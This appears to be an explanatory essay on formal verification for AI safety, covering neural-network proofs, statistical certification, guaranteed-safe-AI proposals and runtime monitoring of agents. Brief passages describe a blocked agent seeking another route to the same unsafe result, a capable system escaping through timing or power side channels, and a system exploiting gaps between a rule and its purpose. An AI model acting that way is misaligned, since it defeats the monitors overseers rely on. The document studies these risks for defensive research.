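Bound propagation is the faster of the two main techniques for proving properties of a neural network. It takes a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit, one layer at a time. The ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units both compute max(0, x), and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but propagating the two units' ranges separately gives an output range of −1 to 1.

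A constraint solver avoids this error by tracking how the units depend on each other, but in the worst case it has to consider every combination of units being on or off. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units. These allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the solver ruled out most of them without checking each one. Current tools combine both techniques and can handle larger networks, mostly for questions such as whether a slightly altered image keeps its label. They have never worked at the scale of a large language model, so researchers have no earlier success at that scale to revive.

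*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal verification, calls proving things about the learned network itself "a nonstarter". It treats a 2024 study by Jason Gross and colleagues as the last serious chance for that approach. They shortened proofs about small transformers by using an understanding of how the models work, but even for a toy problem, the computation required grew almost with the cube of the model's width. With cubic growth, increasing the width from 32 to 4,096 would require about two million times as much computation.

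The PLDI keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (June 2026) presented ways to certify properties such as secure code generation and a low risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). For a large model, the guarantee can be statistical. If 3,000 randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to conversations drawn in the same way, so it does not cover attackers, who choose their conversations deliberately.

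Researchers could test the pessimistic view with little compute by proving one simple property of a very small transformer, then repeating the proof as they double its width several times. If the compute required keeps rising about eightfold with each doubling, better chips will not make such proofs practical for large models.

### Verifying what an AI system does

A more ambitious proposal, made by David Dalrymple and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is to verify the effects of an AI system's actions. This requires three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. *Provably safe systems* (2023) had already used similar reasoning to argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop a terrorist's plan to use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a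 laboratory and spread it with drones.

The proof would only be as good as the model of the world it relies on. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of what it does in a human body. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the proposal aims to go far beyond the models that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, considers verification an important part of AI safety but warns against "over-claiming". It also questions whether restricting AI to harmless tools would be stable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying out the answer.

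Checking individual actions is more practical. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of verification for AI agents' plans and finds that the most mature approach is runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent works. It is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. No approach in the review could at once catch every unsafe plan, accept every safe one, work at scale, represent the real situation correctly and keep the agent useful.

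In one reviewed study of simulated customer service, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. An agent may give up when a monitor blocks it, or try another route to the same unsafe result. A small experiment on such a monitor should therefore count safely completed tasks and compare the monitor with a plain list of permitted actions. If the monitor's formal rules don't produce more safe completions than the list does, they are not worth the effort to write.

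Some supporters have moved from proving that an AI system is safe to securing the software around it. The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). The *Beliefs* essay proposes a barrier that lets an AI system's code run only if the system can prove that it meets a human-written specification. It calls this one layer of defence among several, since a very capable system might still escape through a side channel that the proof does not cover, such as timing or power use.

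The British research agency ARIA now funds this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the projects, Keystone, in which researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere are building verified software for running language models. A fault in such software could expose one customer's queries to another customer using the same GPU.

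### Difficult or merely expensive

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* opens with a distinction that applies to all five methods: "Some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive." Cheaper computation can make longer proofs, larger kernel matrices and more test questions affordable, but developers still face the difficulty of working out what they want.

Language models often draft specifications that have the wrong meaning, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds this problem in work on AI agents too. Even with better drafting, "we need to know what we want", as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out. People disagree about borderline cases of an instruction such as "do not manipulate the user", and a capable system could exploit any gap between the written rule and its purpose.

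Some limits may come from logic. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the incompleteness of mathematics to AI (NIST, 2026). NIST takes the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Such a result does not rule out proofs about particular systems, just as Gödel's theorems did not stop mathematicians from proving other theorems.

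People also have to adopt what researchers build. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web connections, but few organisations use it. Most kept OpenSSL, which has no such proof, and switching would have meant rewriting their applications to fit a different interface. AI could do much of that rewriting, but it would not remove the incentive problem that the cyber resilience essay describes, in which everyone benefits from a verified library but its maintainers bear most of the burden.
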